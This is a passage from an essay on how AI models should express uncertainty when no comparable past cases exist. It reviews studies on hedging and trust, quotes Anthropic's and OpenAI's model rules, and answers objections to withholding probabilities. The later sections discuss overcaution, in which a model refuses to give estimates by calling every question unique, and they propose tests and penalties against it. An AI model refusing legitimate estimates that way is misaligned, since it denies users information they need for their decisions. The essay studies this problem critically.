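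Expressing doubt doesn't necessarily improve users' decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment in which hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, but no more accurate. In another study it reviews, people followed high-confidence recommendations more than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. This is a serious problem for the lunar authority, since the user has no better reference class than the model does.

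General warnings seem to change attitudes more than decisions. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health advice, warnings about risk lowered trust in language models on every measure, but participants remained about as confident in their decisions on whether to rely on the advice. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matches each claim in an answer with its evidence. Its 26 participants trusted the model less with the display, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly, though a study this small could have missed a moderate change.

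Supporting material can make readers trust an estimate too much. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations increased reliance without improving decisions, and in which citations increased trust although they supported the answer only weakly. A careful account of two failed reference classes might likewise make "5% to 30%" look well researched.

The research on human speakers that Ulmer and colleagues review is somewhat encouraging. Confident speakers persuade people at first but lose credibility when they prove wrong, while trust in speakers who hedge lasts longer. That benefit depends on listeners finding out who was right, which takes a year in the authority's case.

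These experiments mostly concern answers that are right or wrong, and none of them tests a message about a missing reference class. A direct test would offer people two investments, each given a 50% chance of success. The model would base one estimate on thousands of past cases and explain that it had found no comparable cases for the other. If the message works, people should keep more money in reserve, or pay more for further information, only for the second investment.

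### What developers ask of their models

Developers already ask for something close to this in their published rules. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to acknowledge "its own uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant" and to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". In its *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), OpenAI asks the assistant to be "forthright with the user about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions".

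Neither passage covers the case where the confidence itself has no good basis. A model that sincerely holds 12% and reports 12% meets Anthropic's wording on confidence. Other passages come closer to covering this case. Anthropic rules out creating false impressions through "technically true statements" or "misleading implicature", and giving a bare 12% implies that something supports it. OpenAI counts it as lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Learning that no comparable case exists would surely change how a mining company understood the number.

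Anthropic's rules also limit refusals to give a probability. Anthropic calls "deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people" epistemic cowardice, and it tells Claude never to treat unhelpfulness as automatically safe. Claude can refuse without being vague or unhelpful if it names the reference classes that failed and the options that remain.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI revised its rules to clarify how assistants should handle unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The rules describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and OpenAI writes that they are "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today".

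### Objections to withholding a number

Pundits have long avoided being proved wrong by saying that something "could well happen", and a model's refusal to give a probability may look like a more respectable way to do the same. Reviewers can still check the reasons for refusing by taking a sample of refusals, searching for usable reference classes and counting how often the model missed one. The model can also log a private best guess with each refusal. After several hundred questions have resolved, developers can see whether those guesses were any good, as with the forecaster's 400 marked questions. If they were, the model was refusing too often.

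Reporting too often that no probability is warranted is the more likely failure, because a model can describe almost any question as unique. No two companies or patients are identical, but a model that refused on those grounds would withhold the kind of estimates that insurance and medicine rely on. Developers can discourage this by pairing each question that lacks a reference class with a similar-looking one that has a good class, and penalizing refusals on the second. People will disagree about how to classify borderline questions, such as whether a pandemic will occur in the next decade. The penalty also has to be large enough to reduce needless refusals, but small enough that the model doesn't go back to inventing numbers.

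*Beyond Quantification* argues that many important uncertainties in professional work can't be reduced to percentages, such as a doctor's doubt about whether to document possible domestic abuse or a teacher's doubt about whether material is culturally sensitive. It proposes that members of each profession decide together how AI systems should express such doubts. The argument is persuasive when the doubt is about what one ought to do, because no later event will show that documenting the abuse was "70% appropriate". But the doctor also faces the factual question of how often a certain pattern of injuries results from abuse. That question has a reference class, and leaving out the figure could harm the patient. A model should give a number for the factual question and keep it separate from the question of what to do.

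The hardest objection is that the mining company still has to decide by Friday. Often it can decide with less than a probability, as with the lease application and the choice between renting and waiting. The model can also look for ways to keep the decision reversible, such as a lease with a break clause. Sometimes neither is enough, because the range includes the break-even point and the company can't postpone or undo its choice. The company will then act on someone's guess, and the model's may be better informed than the director's. If the company asks the model for its guess, the model should give a round number and repeat beside it that no past cases support it, since the number is the part most likely to reach the board.
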